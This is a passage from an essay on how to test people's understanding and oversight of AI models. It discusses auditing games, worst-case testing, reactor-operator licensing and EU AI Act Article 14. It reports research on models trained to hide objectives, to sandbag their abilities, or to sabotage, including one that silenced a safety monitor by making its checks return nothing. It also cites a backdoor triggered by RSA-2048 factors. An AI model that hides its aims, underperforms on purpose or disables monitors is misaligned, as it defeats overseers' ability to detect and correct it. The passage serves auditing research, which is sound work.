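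Testing how well people predict a model's behaviour could mislead in three ways. First, success at predicting ordinary behaviour may not carry over to the dangerous cases, which examiners may be unable to test directly. A standard example is a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody knows how to factor it, so no examiner could write the prompt that triggers the misbehaviour. Second, a person might predict a model well just by being good at guessing what text comes next. Third, developers could train a similar model and watch what it does, which would give good predictions without any extra understanding.

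Recent work gets around the last objection. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, studied a stage of training in which a model learns to prefer some answers to others. They examined the training data and the model's activations to predict, without running that stage, how it would change the model's values. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.74, which is evidence that they had found something in the data that shapes the model's values. This doesn't answer the first objection, because a method that predicts general shifts in values may miss a rare and dangerous exception.

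### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it, which is the equivalent of fault injection in a program. Hubinger objects that these games mainly test the auditors' tools. If auditors can find planted flaws in many models, their tools are probably good, but this doesn't show how well a developer understands the particular model it wants to release.

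*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes the best-known game, which Anthropic ran in 2025. Anthropic trained a model to pursue high ratings from the systems that score answers during training, even when this would leave users worse off, and to hide this aim. Four teams investigated the model, and three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model prompts, while the others could also examine its internals and training data.

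People can play such a game only once before they know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) repeated it with an AI auditor. A single agent won 13 per cent of the time, and often lost because it fixed on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42 per cent. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on a new game.

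Later games produced very different results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors looked for models that hid their abilities. They classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five when they could use more methods. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reports that a human auditor with an AI agent sorted all five models correctly in under two hours, a result that random guessing would produce one time in 32.

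The three saboteurs in that game did not try to hide. When someone asked one of them to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, it stopped the crashes by making the monitor's checks return nothing. The agent's overall reports and scores still exposed only one of the three. The human auditor caught the other two by reading the most suspicious conversations. The agent had scored each of these correctly, but its summary did not make them stand out from thousands of others.

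*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, gives a better idea of how much finding a flaw depends on the way it was planted. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Given ten guesses per model, an AI agent found the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time through ordinary conversation and 58.0 per cent with the best tool. With that tool, it reached 86.6 per cent on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples, and hardly at all if those models also had stronger training against confessing.

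*How to train your model organism* (2026) found a related pattern in 163 models with planted medical biases. The more often a model put its bias into words, the more often auditors without access to its internals found it, with a rank correlation of 0.79. A win can therefore reflect how often the model verbalises its bias as well as the auditors' skill. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

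All of these games ended once the auditors had said what was wrong. An examiner could continue by asking them to remove the flaw and then checking whether they had damaged anything else.

### Average cases and worst cases

Even a perfect result in one of these tests could leave a rare failure undiscovered. In another comment, Hubinger argued that a test of understanding should provide guarantees about the worst case, because a test that measures only average performance over a narrow range of situations has the same weakness as the behavioural tests it is meant to improve on.

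If developers delete some data, retrain the model and see no flattery in 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the model would still flatter people about 3,000 times in ten million conversations. This might be acceptable for flattery, but not for helping someone cause a disaster. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the model can't tell them apart, and a larger sample doesn't help if it can.

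Hubinger also considered a weaker standard, under which companies would have to explain each failure after it happened. A company that had correctly explained every previous failure would have shown a good deal of understanding. But this standard works only if the early failures are small enough to recover from and the explanations are right. The data-removal test could help check the explanations, since a developer who says that certain documents caused a failure can delete them and see whether the failure goes away.

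### Licensing reactor operators

Overseers may also need to correct an AI system while it is running, usually without being able to retrain it. The United States has long tested a comparable ability in nuclear reactor operators. Part 55 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules requires licence applicants to pass both a written examination and an operating test.

The written examination covers subjects such as reactor theory, the plant's design and its emergency systems. In the operating test, applicants have to show that they understand the necessary actions and can carry them out. They go through the plant with an examiner and run a simulated control room while the examiner introduces faults. Working with the rest of the crew, they have to notice alarms, work out what the readings mean and bring the reactor under control. A high mark in the written examination can't make up for failing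 the operating test. Once licensed, operators take an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years.

This assessment of reactor operators pairs an explanation test with a practical one, and neither can replace the other. The practical test isn't a full modification test, because operators follow approved procedures and don't redesign the reactor. It is closer to the goal-achievement test that Bieger and Thórisson proposed for electronic circuits, with the added difficulty that something has broken.

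Two differences make the arrangement hard to copy for AI. Engineers understand reactors well enough to build simulators that respond much as the plant would, including in accidents that have never happened there. An AI overseer can practise on the real model in a closed environment, but nobody can list all the ways it might fail. A reactor licence also covers a particular plant, which may run for decades, whereas companies often replace a model within months. Overseers would have to retake the test for each new model, or examiners would need evidence that skill with one model carries over to the next.

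### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a rule on human oversight but no equivalent of the operating test. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those used to choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

Under the Article, the system's design must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its relevant abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the temptation to trust it too much. They should also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it safely with a button or something similar. These last two abilities let overseers correct the system in practice, though someone can use a stop button without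 knowing what went wrong.

Most of these demands concern the system rather than the person overseeing it. Article 26 separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither Article requires overseers to pass an examination or show that they can catch a fault. A company could therefore train its staff and give them a stop button without testing whether they would recognise when to press it.

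Under the Act's original schedule, Article 14 would begin to apply to uses such as hiring and lending on 2 August 2026, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, on 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Whether Article 14 already applies to uses like hiring and lending depends on whether that postponement has become law.

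An organisation could test its overseers before any law requires it to. For a system that ranks job applicants, an examiner could alter a copy to mark down everyone with an employment gap, then mix its rankings with sound ones. The overseers would have to notice the pattern, reverse the affected decisions and leave the others alone.
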